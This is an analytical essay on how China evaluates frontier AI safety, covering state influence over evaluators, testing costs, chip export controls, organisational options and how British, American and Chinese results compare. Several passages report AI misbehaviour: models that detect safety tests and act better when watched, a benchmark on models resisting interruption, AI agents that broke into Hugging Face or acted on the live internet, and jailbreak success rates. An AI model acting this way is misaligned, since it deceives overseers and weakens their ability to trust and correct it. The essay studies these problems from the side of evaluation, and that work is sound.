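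His conclusion is plausible, but the episode is weaker evidence for it than it first appears. No official order has become public, so Z.AI may have acted on its lawyers' advice or out of caution. Self-censorship would still support the premise, since a company that guesses what officials want is not acting freely either. But governments have a legitimate reason to control lists of unrepaired flaws, because attackers can use them. The ledger also embarrassed neither Z.AI nor Beijing, and if anything it made Chinese models look good at finding flaws. The episode therefore shows that official channels can displace a company's own, but not that officials suppress unfavourable safety evaluations.

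The rules on incidents matter more for an evaluator. China requires serious cybersecurity incidents to be reported to the authorities, but not to the public. The United States has no comprehensive federal duty of public disclosure either, but when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the public first heard about it from Hugging Face. Colville thinks a Chinese victim would be less likely to speak out, and points to a decline in public information about emergencies under Xi Jinping. A Chinese evaluator that discovered such an incident might have to report it to the authorities without telling the public.

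The state also directs what evaluators look for. *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Content Rules* (Jackson, 2025) cites a *Financial Times* report that the internet regulator reviews models by asking them about politically sensitive topics, including Xi Jinping. Huawei and Zhejiang University built a version of DeepSeek-R1 to satisfy such demands. It blocked nearly all of 14 common threats but succeeded only a little over 40% of the time against jailbreaks such as role play and encrypted requests.

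Even so, Chinese bodies with state links can publish unflattering findings about Chinese developers, so the second premise is false in its strongest form. Fangcun, which grew out of a state university, criticised the country's best-known model by name. Zeng Yi's Beijing institute, which works under the city government, went further by publishing the violation rate of each named model in ForesightSafety Bench (Tong et al.). DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale committed violations in 100% of cases on one measure, as did OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on another, which tested whether a model lets people interrupt it.

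Zeng has also been outspoken in official publications. On 30 September 2026 he wrote in *Study Times*, a newspaper of the Central Party School, that nobody should deploy superintelligent AI until scientists had confirmed it was safe and controllable. He warned of a "Chernobyl moment" if the world kept covering up problems and putting competition before governance.

This criticism was politically safe, because Fangcun and Zeng's institute embarrassed a private company over risks that official guidance already recognised. TC260 had warned in September about models that deceive evaluators. No Chinese evaluator is known to have published bad results about a system that a ministry uses, or to have revealed an accident that officials wanted to keep quiet, though outsiders cannot tell how many reports went unpublished. The evidence therefore supports a narrower premise, that Chinese evaluators can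 criticise Chinese models in public, but probably not when the criticism reflects badly on the government.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion is too strong, because readers can sometimes check a result without trusting whoever produced it. ForesightSafety Bench placed the DeepSeek series level with Claude or slightly below it, while CAISI had found older DeepSeek models much easier to jailbreak than American ones. Each result favors the evaluator's own country, but the evaluations used different model versions and different tests, so both may be correct. Anyone with the DeepSeek models' weights could check by running both sets of tests.

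### Domestic safety and foreign trust

A defender of a state evaluator could argue that China mainly needs independence from developers. If an institute accurately reports a model's dangers to regulators, they can delay its release, and it makes little difference to safety whether foreigners read the report. Most countries handle some of their most sensitive security testing this way.

A confidential report that stops a dangerous release protects people in China and elsewhere, but relying on such reports assumes that the regulators who receive them want bad news. An institute under a ministry that promotes the AI industry might be free of every company and still feel pressure to approve the national champion. The US institute has the same problem because it is part of the Department of Commerce. Independence from developers therefore requires some distance from the officials responsible for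 the developers' success.

Secrecy also causes problems within China. Operators of power grids and hospitals need to know which models are risky. Evaluators improve when other people find their mistakes, and because the Shanghai AI Laboratory published its report, anyone could find the swapped scores in it. When developers keep their tests private, even basic facts may become public only through leaks. For example, SCMP (2025) relied on an unnamed person for its report that DeepSeek had privately tested its models for severe risks.

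Foreign governments cannot see the confidential reports, and the published ones may leave out the worst cases. To trust the results, they would need the evaluator to be free to decide what it publishes, or a way to verify results that does not depend on the evaluator's freedom. The defender's reply therefore holds for domestic safety but not for foreign trust, at least for models that foreigners cannot test themselves.

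### Safeguards

Some safeguards would help without requiring China to make its institutes politically independent, which is unlikely in the near future.

An evaluator should publish enough detail for others to repeat its tests, including the model version, instructions, number of attempts and scoring rules. It can keep dangerous test items private and let a trusted outside group inspect them. Fangcun mostly used tests that others had developed, which should make them easier to repeat. An official could still choose the tests, but publication would let readers see what the evaluator had left out.

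Fixed reporting rules would make suppression easier to notice. Before testing begins, the evaluator would announce which models it will test and when it will report, and promise to name every model whatever the result. A government could still override these rules, but outsiders would see that a promised report or model name was missing. Under the same rules, CAICT would have had to name every model it tested. When details of flaws are too dangerous to release, the evaluator could publish the number of undisclosed flaws without describing them, as Z.AI's ledger did.

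Replication by outsiders is probably the strongest safeguard, because it works even when nobody trusts the evaluator. It is easy for open-weight models after release, and CAISI already tests Chinese ones, but it is much harder for closed models and before release. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting proposes tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. She notes that cryptography can prove to an outside party that something happened without revealing the model's weights or data. Such records could reveal that an evaluator tested a weaker version or altered a log, but not whether the tests were difficult enough.

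In September 2026, Chinese users discovered that Z.AI's coding assistant had been uploading their code without consent. The company said it had deleted the data, but users could not confirm this because only the company held the key that encrypted the files. The Indian Express' *China's Z.ai disables AI coding assistant features after security issue* reports that Z.AI then cited an assessment by NSFOCUS, a Chinese security company, and a think tank affiliated with the industry ministry, which found that the data was gone. Z.AI promised to release the full report. The assessment may be accurate, but until the report appeared, users had to rely on a state-linked body's findings as described by the company under investigation.

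Disclosing funding is the easiest of these measures. Fangcun made a start by stating that no developer paid for a particular test. A fuller statement would disclose the evaluator's investors, government grants and largest customers, and whether it sells protective products to the companies it assesses. State institutes should also disclose which ministry funds them and whether that ministry can see or change a report before publication.

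## Staff, money, computing power and organisational form

If CnAISDA received UK AISI's budget, it would have about $89 million a year but no known staff of its own. Hiring a hundred engineers and researchers at $200,000 each, an illustrative figure that includes overheads, would cost $20 million and leave more than three quarters of the budget unspent.

CnAISDA could probably have a working test team within a year. It could recruit evaluators from its eight founding members, download Inspect for free, rent computing power and test open-weight models such as Kimi K3 with their safeguards removed. It could pay a security company to build simulated networks and pay human experts to attempt the same tasks as the models. Its first cyber-attack results might well go further than the Shanghai AI Laboratory's, simply because it could afford much longer runs.

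The money would not give the association access to DeepSeek's next model before release. DeepSeek would have to agree to that, or a regulator would have to order it. The association would also still need a ministry willing to take responsibility for it, and permission to publish results that embarrass a ministry. Experience also takes time to build. More than two and a half years after it was founded, UK AISI took three days to notice that its agents were acting on the live internet. A new Chinese team could read the British incident report, but it would still have to train people to monitor a dangerous test and stop it.

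### What a round of tests costs

Running the tests is often the cheapest part of an evaluation. Every figure in this table is invented, to show how the costs compare.

| Item | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running the tests, small token budget | 200 tasks, 10 runs each, 5 million tokens a run, $2 per million tokens | $20,000 |
| Running the tests, large token budget | The same, with 100 million tokens a run | $400,000 |
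| Writing the tasks | One engineer-week per task at $4,000 | $800,000 |
| Human baselines | Three experts per task, eight hours each, $150 an hour | $720,000 |
| Live monitoring | Five full-time staff at $200,000 each | $1 million a year |

A university group could pay for the small round out of an ordinary grant. The large round costs twenty times as much, but UK AISI's budget would cover more than 200 large rounds a year. Prices differ between models. At $20 per million tokens, the large round would cost $4 million, which would strain a university's budget but not a national institute's.

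Writing the tasks and timing the experts cost $1.52 million in this example, almost four times the larger token bill. An evaluator can reuse the tasks and timings for the next model, which lowers the cost per model. But good tasks eventually stop being useful, as UK AISI found with Mythos Preview. Harder tasks take longer to write, and an expert may need 20 hours to complete one, as with The Last Ones, instead of the eight assumed here.

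Monitoring is expensive because agents run through the night. Keeping one person on watch for all 168 hours of the week takes at least four full-time staff, or five allowing for holidays and illness. A secure facility also needs separate networks, guarded machines for any unreleased weights, and someone to check that nothing has left the facility.

Biological uplift trials require more than computing power. An evaluator must also pay for bench space and materials, specialists to design a harmless task that resembles a dangerous one, and safety officers to supervise the work. A trial can take months however much computing power is available, and the model being tested may be out of date by the end.

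### Chip controls and safety testing

At the July 2026 conference in Shanghai, several Chinese contacts told Alvin Wang Graylin that US limits on chips leave laboratories with fewer resources for testing. They argued that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let China have more computing power, because laboratories that are short of it tend to cut corners. Graylin and colleagues give no figures for this. These contacts had an interest in making the argument, since export controls and blacklists were their main grievance against the United States.

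The invented example allows a rough check of the claim. A model needs about two calculations per token for each active parameter, meaning each parameter it uses to process that token. With 50 billion active parameters, the large round of tests would take about 2 × 10²² calculations. By ChinaTalk's figures, training the largest released Chinese model took about 2 × 10²⁵, a thousand times as many. Twenty such rounds would take about 2% as much computation as the training. Long contexts and inefficient hardware could raise that share, but it would have to rise a great deal before testing became a serious burden.

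Chip controls therefore explain limited testing better than they explain skipping tests altogether. A laboratory with too few chips has to divide them among training, serving paying customers and evaluation, which brings in no revenue. Graylin found that the shortage also takes up engineers' time at Chinese laboratories, because adapting a model to Chinese-made chips is laborious. Some of those engineers could otherwise be building tests, and the loss of their time may limit evaluation more than the lack of computing power does.

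The controls became tighter on 19 November 2026, when the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. Chinese companies had been getting around earlier limits by renting advanced chips in data centres abroad, many of them in Southeast Asia, and the rule is meant to stop this. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China or other countries under US arms embargoes. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions, and the agency counts linked data centres as one. Advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also need a licence,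 unless the buyer is American-owned.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that it takes 758 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips to exceed it, or 334 of the newer B200s. If an evaluator rented 94 servers with eight H100s each, just under the limit, and each server handled 5,000 tokens a second (also an invented figure), it could finish the large round of tests in about five days. If a very large model ran at a tenth of that speed, the round would take seven weeks, which is slow for a test before release but still possible.

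In practice, an evaluator might struggle to get those 94 servers. The limit applies to the total a data centre provides to all its Chinese customers, so a single developer could use up the whole allowance. The rule's summary lists an exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media, but none for safety testing. An evaluator's best hope would be a licence, since officials review applications case by case. According to the National Law Review, the rule does not cover chips inside the United States, but a Chinese state body would be unlikely to want to run its most sensitive tests there.

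It could also buy its own chips. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 20 November that the H200 was still the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese buyers had ordered few of them while the country built up its own chip industry (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Bessent was defending his government's policy, but if he is right, some chips good enough for testing are available and unsold.

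Chinese-made chips are another option. Practitioners at the Shanghai conference described Huawei's chips as roughly two generations behind the best, but Graylin and colleagues saw several Chinese manufacturers display clusters labelled as tested or "ready" for models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Huawei's newest system links up to 8,192 chips to compensate for their individual weakness. This helps more with training than with the cost of running a finished model, so tests on Chinese hardware would probably be expensive per token. A national institute could afford this because tokens account for little of the total cost.

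The controls would probably not stop a well-funded Chinese institute from testing models with token budgets as large as Britain's. They would hurt small university teams and private testers more, because these cannot easily buy a cluster or outbid a developer for rented computing time.

### The supply of evaluators

Nobody seems to have published a count of China's evaluation researchers, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Several institutions employ people who can carry out evaluations. The Shanghai AI Laboratory runs OpenCompass, an evaluation platform that covers hundreds of benchmarks, and has a research programme called AI45 that studies topics such as interpretability and robot safety. CAICT has a testing platform called Fangsheng. Within a year of being founded, Fangcun was testing DeepSeek's models.

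Paul Triolo, in the same collection as Graylin, argues that building frontier models teaches people how to test them. A good evaluator has to understand how a model behaves under different settings, how safety training affects its other abilities, and how test questions leak into training data. China has several companies near the frontier, so if Triolo is right, it has far more potential evaluators than its safety papers suggest.

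Most of them already have jobs, though, at companies that need them to build the next model or adapt it to Chinese chips. A public institute would have to compete with those companies on salary or offer something else, such as access to unreleased models or influence over policy. This is possible, since UK AISI recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Consolidation in the Chinese industry may also help, because some engineers whose models are no longer being promoted may be looking for work. Graylin writes that more than 100 models were on show at the 2025 Shanghai conference and far fewer a year later.

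The scarcest staff are probably people who know AI as well as biology or chemistry, the area that the Shanghai laboratory dropped from its second report. Money would help to train such people over several years but would not produce many within one year.

CnAISDA's most obvious recruits also work for its own members, a problem UK AISI did not have. If it hired fifty evaluators from Shanghai, Tsinghua and CAICT, it would look like a real institute, but China would have no more evaluators than before. Members would object less to secondments, in which staff keep their posts and spend a year or two on joint tests, but the evaluators would have divided loyalties.

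### The Canadian and French networks

Singer and colleagues compare CnAISDA's structure with those of the Canadian, French and Indian institutes. Canada and France have published enough about their institutes to show what an institute organised as a network can do.

The Canadian government launched its institute in November 2024 with 50 million Canadian dollars over five years. A dedicated office inside the innovation ministry handles policy and foreign relations. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research funds projects that researchers propose, while the National Research Council runs those that the government wants. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), the government's projects numbered 13 and covered subjects such as deepfake detection, autonomous agents, and benchmarks for AI models. The researchers' projects included one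 on AI-generated material in the justice system and one on bias against dialects.

The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's clearest record of testing comes from joint exercises. It contributed tests in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to multilingual evaluations led by Singapore and Britain, and published joint results with other institutes in February 2025. It also has an agreement on safety research and testing with Cohere, the main Canadian developer. When the institute opened, a senior official told The Logic that its mandate included testing models, but that Ottawa had not decided which risks to check for or whether to test before release. Its public record since then shows no pre-release test of a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. In July 2026 it published advice on what evaluators should report, which is useful but much easier than doing the evaluations.

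*National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026) reported further commitments of more than $200 million in total to the institute and three Canadian research centres. In December 2026, the government gave the institute another $2 million for research on cyber defence, days after disclosing an AI-enabled attack on its own systems (Global News, *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*, 2026). The institute also relies on Britain, and the two governments renewed their partnership in October (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026).

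France gave its network stronger central direction. The economy ministry's enterprise directorate and the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security jointly steer the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA). Its members are the national cybersecurity agency, the computing research institute Inria, the national testing laboratory, and a government team of data specialists that supports regulators. LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l'IA* (2026) describes INESIA's programme of 11 projects for 2026 and 2027. Several support the regulators who enforce the European Union's AI Act. Others develop ways to check detectors of AI-generated content or to test the security of products that contain AI. One is meant to build test data on severe risks as a counterweight to the developers' own analyses.

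INESIA needs that project because France has so little information of its own. A year after the institute's creation, LeMagIT wrote that outsiders generally have to rely on what developers say about offensive cyber capabilities and about nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical threats. Inria has since launched a €13.5 million research programme on the safety and reliability of AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Billet : Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). France and Germany also agreed in July 2026 to coordinate their evaluation bodies, but Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* (2026) found no projects or funding in their declaration.

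The Canadian and French precedents are not very encouraging for CnAISDA. Both networks have a government department in charge and their own money, yet they have mostly funded research, built tools and joined other countries' tests. CnAISDA has a similar structure but no department in charge and no known budget. However, several of its members had already tested frontier models for severe risks, which gives it an advantage over both networks.

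### Four ways to organise Chinese testing

The cheapest change would be a secretariat that coordinates the members' tests. Perhaps ten or twenty people could keep a calendar of new models, assign risks to members, and publish the results in a common format. The members already specialise to some extent. Triolo thinks that institutions in Shanghai are building the technical tools while those in Beijing work out which risks to test for and why. A secretariat could start within months, and the government would not have to choose one member over the others.

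But the secretariat would depend on members that answer to other organisations and define safety differently. CAICT's Fangsheng platform, as IAPS describes it, tests for gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality", with a few items on whether a model's output includes demands for its own rights. The Shanghai laboratory's SALAD-Bench includes biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Someone would have to choose between such tests, and a secretariat without money or authority would probably include them all. Members would have little reason to resist such a weak body, although some might object if Tsinghua, already the hub, also supplied the staff.

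China could instead make one member the lead laboratory. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is the obvious candidate, since it has the best published record and the engineers to run large tests. It could begin almost at once. But the lead evaluator would then have a conflict of interest, because it also develops models. Graylin and colleagues note that it is a commercial operation too. Alibaba would have good reason to refuse such a laboratory access to unreleased weights. The government could separate the testing division from the rest, with its own director, budget and building, but that would be close to founding a new institute.

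CAICT would have fewer conflicts of interest as lead laboratory, and IAPS thinks it has considerable influence over companies through its leading role in the AI Industry Alliance. But CAICT has published much less on dangerous capabilities. The other members would resist whichever one was chosen. Choosing a lead laboratory would reopen the 2024 contest to be China's AISI, with Shanghai and Beijing on opposite sides.

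A new state institute would offer more than the other options. It could have permanent staff, secure facilities and a legal right to test models before release, and developers would have one place to send them. It would also be the slowest and most expensive option, and its work would depend heavily on which government body oversaw it. It might spend its time on forbidden content if it sat under the internet regulator, or hesitate to delay a national champion's release if it sat under the industry ministry. Graylin reports that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, so a state institute would sometimes be testing the state's own investment. Its founders could reduce the problem by placing it directly under the State Council, which has no single industry to promote.

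A new institute would meet the strongest resistance. CnAISDA's members would lose staff, money and standing to it, and the ministries that share oversight of AI would argue over who controls it. The leadership could overrule them, and might do so after a serious accident, but it has had since the plenum of July 2024 to act and has not.

The government could also accredit private testers and require developers to use one. Companies such as Fangcun can hire quickly and pay market salaries, and several testers could check each other's results. The French programme will take a similar approach on a smaller scale, with outside auditors, probably certified by the cybersecurity agency, carrying out the security tests on AI products. Developers might shop around for a lenient tester, but a regulator could prevent this by assigning the testers itself and paying them from a common fund that developers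 contribute to. The regulator would still need its own staff with enough skill to judge the testers.

Private testing has particular limits in China. Officials are unlikely to let a start-up handle the most dangerous biological or cyber material. Graylin found that central and local governments have been seeking shares in AI start-ups, and a tester that accepted government investment would lose some of its independence from the state. CAICT already offers companies evaluations and certificates, so it would probably see accredited private firms as competitors.

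The most sensible first step is a secretariat with its own budget and perhaps thirty technical staff, enough to repeat a sample of the members' tests and to run the long agent tests that no member has yet shown it can do. At an illustrative salary of $200,000, thirty people would cost $6 million a year. Members could keep their specialities, and private firms could take on routine work under contract. If the government later wanted a state institute, it could build one around this trained team. The members will probably prefer a weaker secretariat that only arranges meetings, which is roughly what they have now.

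## What would make two institutes' results comparable

"Comparable" can mean that two institutes have similar resources, test for a similar range of risks, or reach the same result when they test the same model. A Chinese secretariat with thirty technical staff could run long agent tests, but a British or American official reading the results would still want to know whether their own institute would have reached the same ones.

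Similar resources matter to anyone forecasting whether an institute will keep up with new models. A similar range of tests matters to a government that relies on its own evaluators, since it will learn nothing about biological risk from evaluators who test only for hacking ability. Similar results on the same model matter to anyone who wants to act on a foreign result without repeating the test, such as a British official deciding whether to warn hospitals about a model that only a Chinese institute has examined.

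Agreement is the most important of these for international purposes, and resources predict it poorly. UK AISI has about six times CAISI's budget, yet in July 2026 the two institutes separately judged that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 at short hacking tasks.

### A gap of 25 points

Suppose that two institutes test the same model's ability to break into a practice network. One records 12 successes in 40 runs (30%) and the other records 22 in 40 (55%), a gap of 25 percentage points. These figures are invented. To check whether chance could explain the gap, a statistician would first work out its standard error:

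√(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 40 + 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.107

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives about 21 points, so the approximate 95% interval for the gap runs from 4 to 46 points. The interval excludes zero, so the two set-ups very probably produce different success rates, although the real difference could be very small or very large.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If each institute had instead made ten attempts at each of four tasks of its own choosing, its effective sample size would be little more than four, and the correct interval could easily include zero.

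The interval also doesn't identify the cause of the difference. The second institute may have given the model more tokens, written clearer instructions, built easier networks or counted partial break-ins as successes. To find out, the institutes would have to change one setting at a time. If the first institute repeated its test with the second's token budget and recorded 21 successes, the budget would be the likely cause, but if it recorded 13, they would have to test the other settings.

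Agreement is harder to establish than a difference. If the institutes had recorded 12 and 16 successes, the interval for the difference in their success rates would run from about −11 to 31 points. They would have found no clear difference but could not have ruled out a gap of 30 points.

### British and American tests of Chinese models

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short hacking tasks. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Eighteen tasks were within reach of someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight were meant for people with more than ten years in the field. Both models also had ten runs at The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network. The evaluators then looked for closed models that performed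 about as well and counted the months between release dates.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, a simulated network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models through most of 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. The institute gives less weight to the simulated networks because it has only a few. It also cannot tell whether a model that stalls on one lacks hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. It thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

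CAISI reached much the same conclusion about GLM-5.2 using different tests. One was ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Another was a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag problems. Agreement is more persuasive when the tests differ, because different tests are less likely to share a flaw. But the two institutes are not entirely independent. CAISI rebuilt ExploitBench on UK AISI's Inspect software, and later that month they tested a model together.

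That model was Kimi K3, which they tested before Moonshot published its weights. Because of how the model was hosted, they could run only a few tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the best American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

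On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. This shows that it can complete the attack, but ten attempts are too few to tell how reliably. The true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

Estimates of a single model's ability can differ widely, as they did for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, put the model's hacking ability roughly three to six months behind that of Anthropic's Mythos. Other testers estimated shorter and longer lags.

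| Tester | What it tested | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Benchmarks of its own choosing | About 2 months, as CAISI reads DeepSeek's figures |
| Neo Research | Hacking | 3–6 months behind Mythos |
| UK AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI | The Last Ones | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five fields, including hacking | About 8 months |

These estimates could all be right. Neo Research measured the distance to one very strong model, whereas the others looked for older models at about V4 Pro's level. CAISI's figure also covers mathematics, science, software engineering and abstract reasoning.

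CAISI combines its benchmarks using item response theory, a method from school examinations. Treating models as students and tasks as exam questions, it estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The probability of success is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so a model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI converts abilities to a scale on which 400 points means ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

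Chinese and Western institutes that use different tasks could place their scores on a common scale if they both tested some of the same models. Even without calculating that scale, "about as good as Opus 4.6" means much more to a foreign reader than "39% on our problems".

### Why competent testers disagree

The choice of tasks can change an institute's verdict on a model. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 openly malicious hacking requests, and the model refused most of them. When CAISI told it to build working exploits as an agent in ten ExploitBench tasks, it never refused. If two institutes each ran a different one of these tests, one would report fairly good safeguards and the other would report none.

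Two models can also score about the same on public tasks but differently on private ones. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, CAISI measured 44% for V4 Pro and 60% for Opus 4.6. V4 Pro may have been trained on the public questions, or it may be worse than Opus 4.6 at software, and these scores are not enough to tell which.

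Differences in elicitation can change scores even on simple tests. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower when CAISI left out a prompt from Z.AI that mainly told the model how to format its answer. CAISI also tends to get lower scores than other evaluators on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, which it attributes to differences in prompts, agent software and token budgets. CAISI first reproduced some of Z.AI's published scores to catch mistakes in its own set-up. A Chinese and a Western institute could likewise start by checking that they can reproduce each other's results on a simple test.

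Two institutes may also be testing slightly different models under one name. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.AI seems to offer that version to its own users. It ran the model on its own servers and warned that tests through Z.AI's interface might give different results, especially on safeguards. Even CAISI's own score for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench changed, from 21.4% in early July to 24% in the joint report on Kimi K3, though chance could just about account for the difference.

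The language of the test can matter more than any of this on political questions. CAISI (2025) found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An institute that tested only in English would have missed most of the effect. CAISI also warned that these scores were not directly comparable with those in its DeepSeek report from less than three months earlier, because it had since added questions. Its 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 have no section on political content.

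On politically sensitive topics, two institutes could get the same test results and still reach opposite verdicts. If a model declines to discuss Xi Jinping, a Chinese content-security reviewer would record a pass and an American evaluator would record censorship. Hacking and biology are better subjects for comparison because both governments want to know whether a model makes an attack easier.

### Models that recognise a test

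Two institutes can also get different results for the same model, without either making a mistake, if the model behaves better when it recognises a test and one institute's tests are more realistic than the other's. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the runs where it recognises a test and 40% of the runs where it doesn't. If it recognises the first institute's scenarios 60% of the time, it will misbehave in 22% of that institute's runs. If it recognises the second institute's more realistic scenarios 20% of the time, it will misbehave in 34% of the runs there.

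In 2026, Neo Research measured how often models recognise a test and adjust their behaviour. It used a version of an Anthropic test that puts a model in a fictional situation that threatens its goals or its continued operation. The Next Web reports that Kimi K2.6 recognised the test and adjusted its behaviour in 60% of cases, GLM-5.1 in 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 17%. Claude 4.5 Opus had the highest rate, nearly 80%, so the problem is not limited to Chinese models. The researchers attributed V4 Pro's low rate to weaker reasoning. Its written reasoning showed that it recognised the scenario as fictional, but it did not consistently act on this.

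If the researchers are right about V4 Pro, the problem will grow as Chinese models improve. The rates also differ so much between models that making a scenario more realistic could change their ranking. It might make Kimi K2.6 look considerably worse and leave V4 Pro's score almost unchanged.

Some evidence suggests that the effect is smaller than Neo Research's figures indicate. *Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models* studied eight open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1-0528, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The researchers added remarks such as "this may be a test" to the models' written reasoning, or removed them, and compared the answers. They also compared runs where such remarks occurred naturally with runs where they did not. The answers changed little. But the experiment would not detect a model that recognised a test without writing this down.

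Evaluators can check a model's internal states for signs that it recognises a test without saying so. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues for access to these states because evaluation awareness increasingly affects tests that rely on a model's outputs alone, particularly tests for deception. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends keeping models' reasoning readable to people and giving independent evaluators meaningful access. Chinese and foreign institutes already have equal access to the internal states of open-weight models, so they could report, with each test score, how often the model seemed to recognise the test.

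### Chinese and American results for DeepSeek-R1

The closest existing comparison between a Chinese and a Western institute uses an old model, DeepSeek-R1. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory reported that R1 solved 25% of the hacking problems in CyBench. CAISI also used CyBench, and a table in its report on Kimi K2 Thinking gives scores of 16.7% for the original R1 and 35.5% for the May 2025 update, R1-0528.

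Shanghai's figure lies between the two American figures, so whether it looks high or low depends on which release the laboratory tested. A score of 25% on 40 problems has a 95% interval of roughly 12% to 38%, which includes both. The results are therefore compatible, but the test was too small to show close agreement. The Shanghai team also stopped each attempt after 30 messages, while CAISI usually limits tokens, so the agents may not have had an equal chance to solve the problems.

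The institutes' results on jailbreaks look much further apart. The Shanghai laboratory's single-prompt attacks succeeded against R1 13% or 35% of the time, depending on whether the model had been told it was being monitored. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique.

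The releases and the requests may have differed, but scoring could explain much of the gap by itself. Suppose an evaluator tries ten jailbreaks, one of which works 94% of the time while the other nine each work 5% of the time. The average success rate across all attempts is 14%, but an attacker who has found the best jailbreak would succeed 94% of the time. Shanghai seems to have reported an overall rate, whereas CAISI, in its later work on GLM-5.2, chose the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model.

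No Chinese institute is known to have published a hacking result for GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4 Pro that outsiders could compare with the British and American results. Fangcun's tests of V4 Pro did not cover hacking, and ChinAI noted that CAICT left most of its 2025 results anonymous.

### Scoring whole countries

An alternative to comparing results is to score each country's ability to produce them. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) in November. The report assesses how ready 24 countries are to govern advanced AI. Zeng Yi led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and the contributors included Xue Lan, Wei Kai of CAICT, and staff of several Chinese developers.

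The assessors answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country from public information. They grouped the questions under 22 indicators and gave the country a tier on each, from S (highest) to D. They did not combine the tiers into a national score, and they warned readers not to treat the results as a ranking. Across all the countries, 51% of the tiers for laws and institutions were S or A, compared with 34% for technical safety and evaluation. This suggests that most governments find it easier to write rules than to build testing capacity.

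The indicator closest to evaluation capacity covers red teaming and tests of whole systems. A country reaches tier S if its institutions have published red-team results for specific models and test results for agents or whole systems, and if it has arrangements for assessing safety before deployment. China seems to qualify, since the Shanghai AI Laboratory has published both kinds of result and the 2023 regulation requires an assessment before deployment, although that assessment mainly covers content.

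Britain has also published both kinds of result, but its testing before release is voluntary, and the scheme lists legal databases as the source for its question about assessment before deployment. On a strict reading, Britain would therefore fail that question and receive an A, one tier below China, even though UK AISI tests unreleased models with their filters off.

The checklist records whether something exists but very little about its quality. One modest published agent test gets the same "yes" as years of expensive ones. CnAISDA might be enough for a "yes" on the question of whether a country has a national safety institute "or equivalent". The assessors answered "no" when they found no public evidence, so confidential testing doesn't count. None of the questions about testing covers how many tokens an evaluator allows, whether it can switch off safeguards, or whether it may publish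 a result that embarrasses the government.

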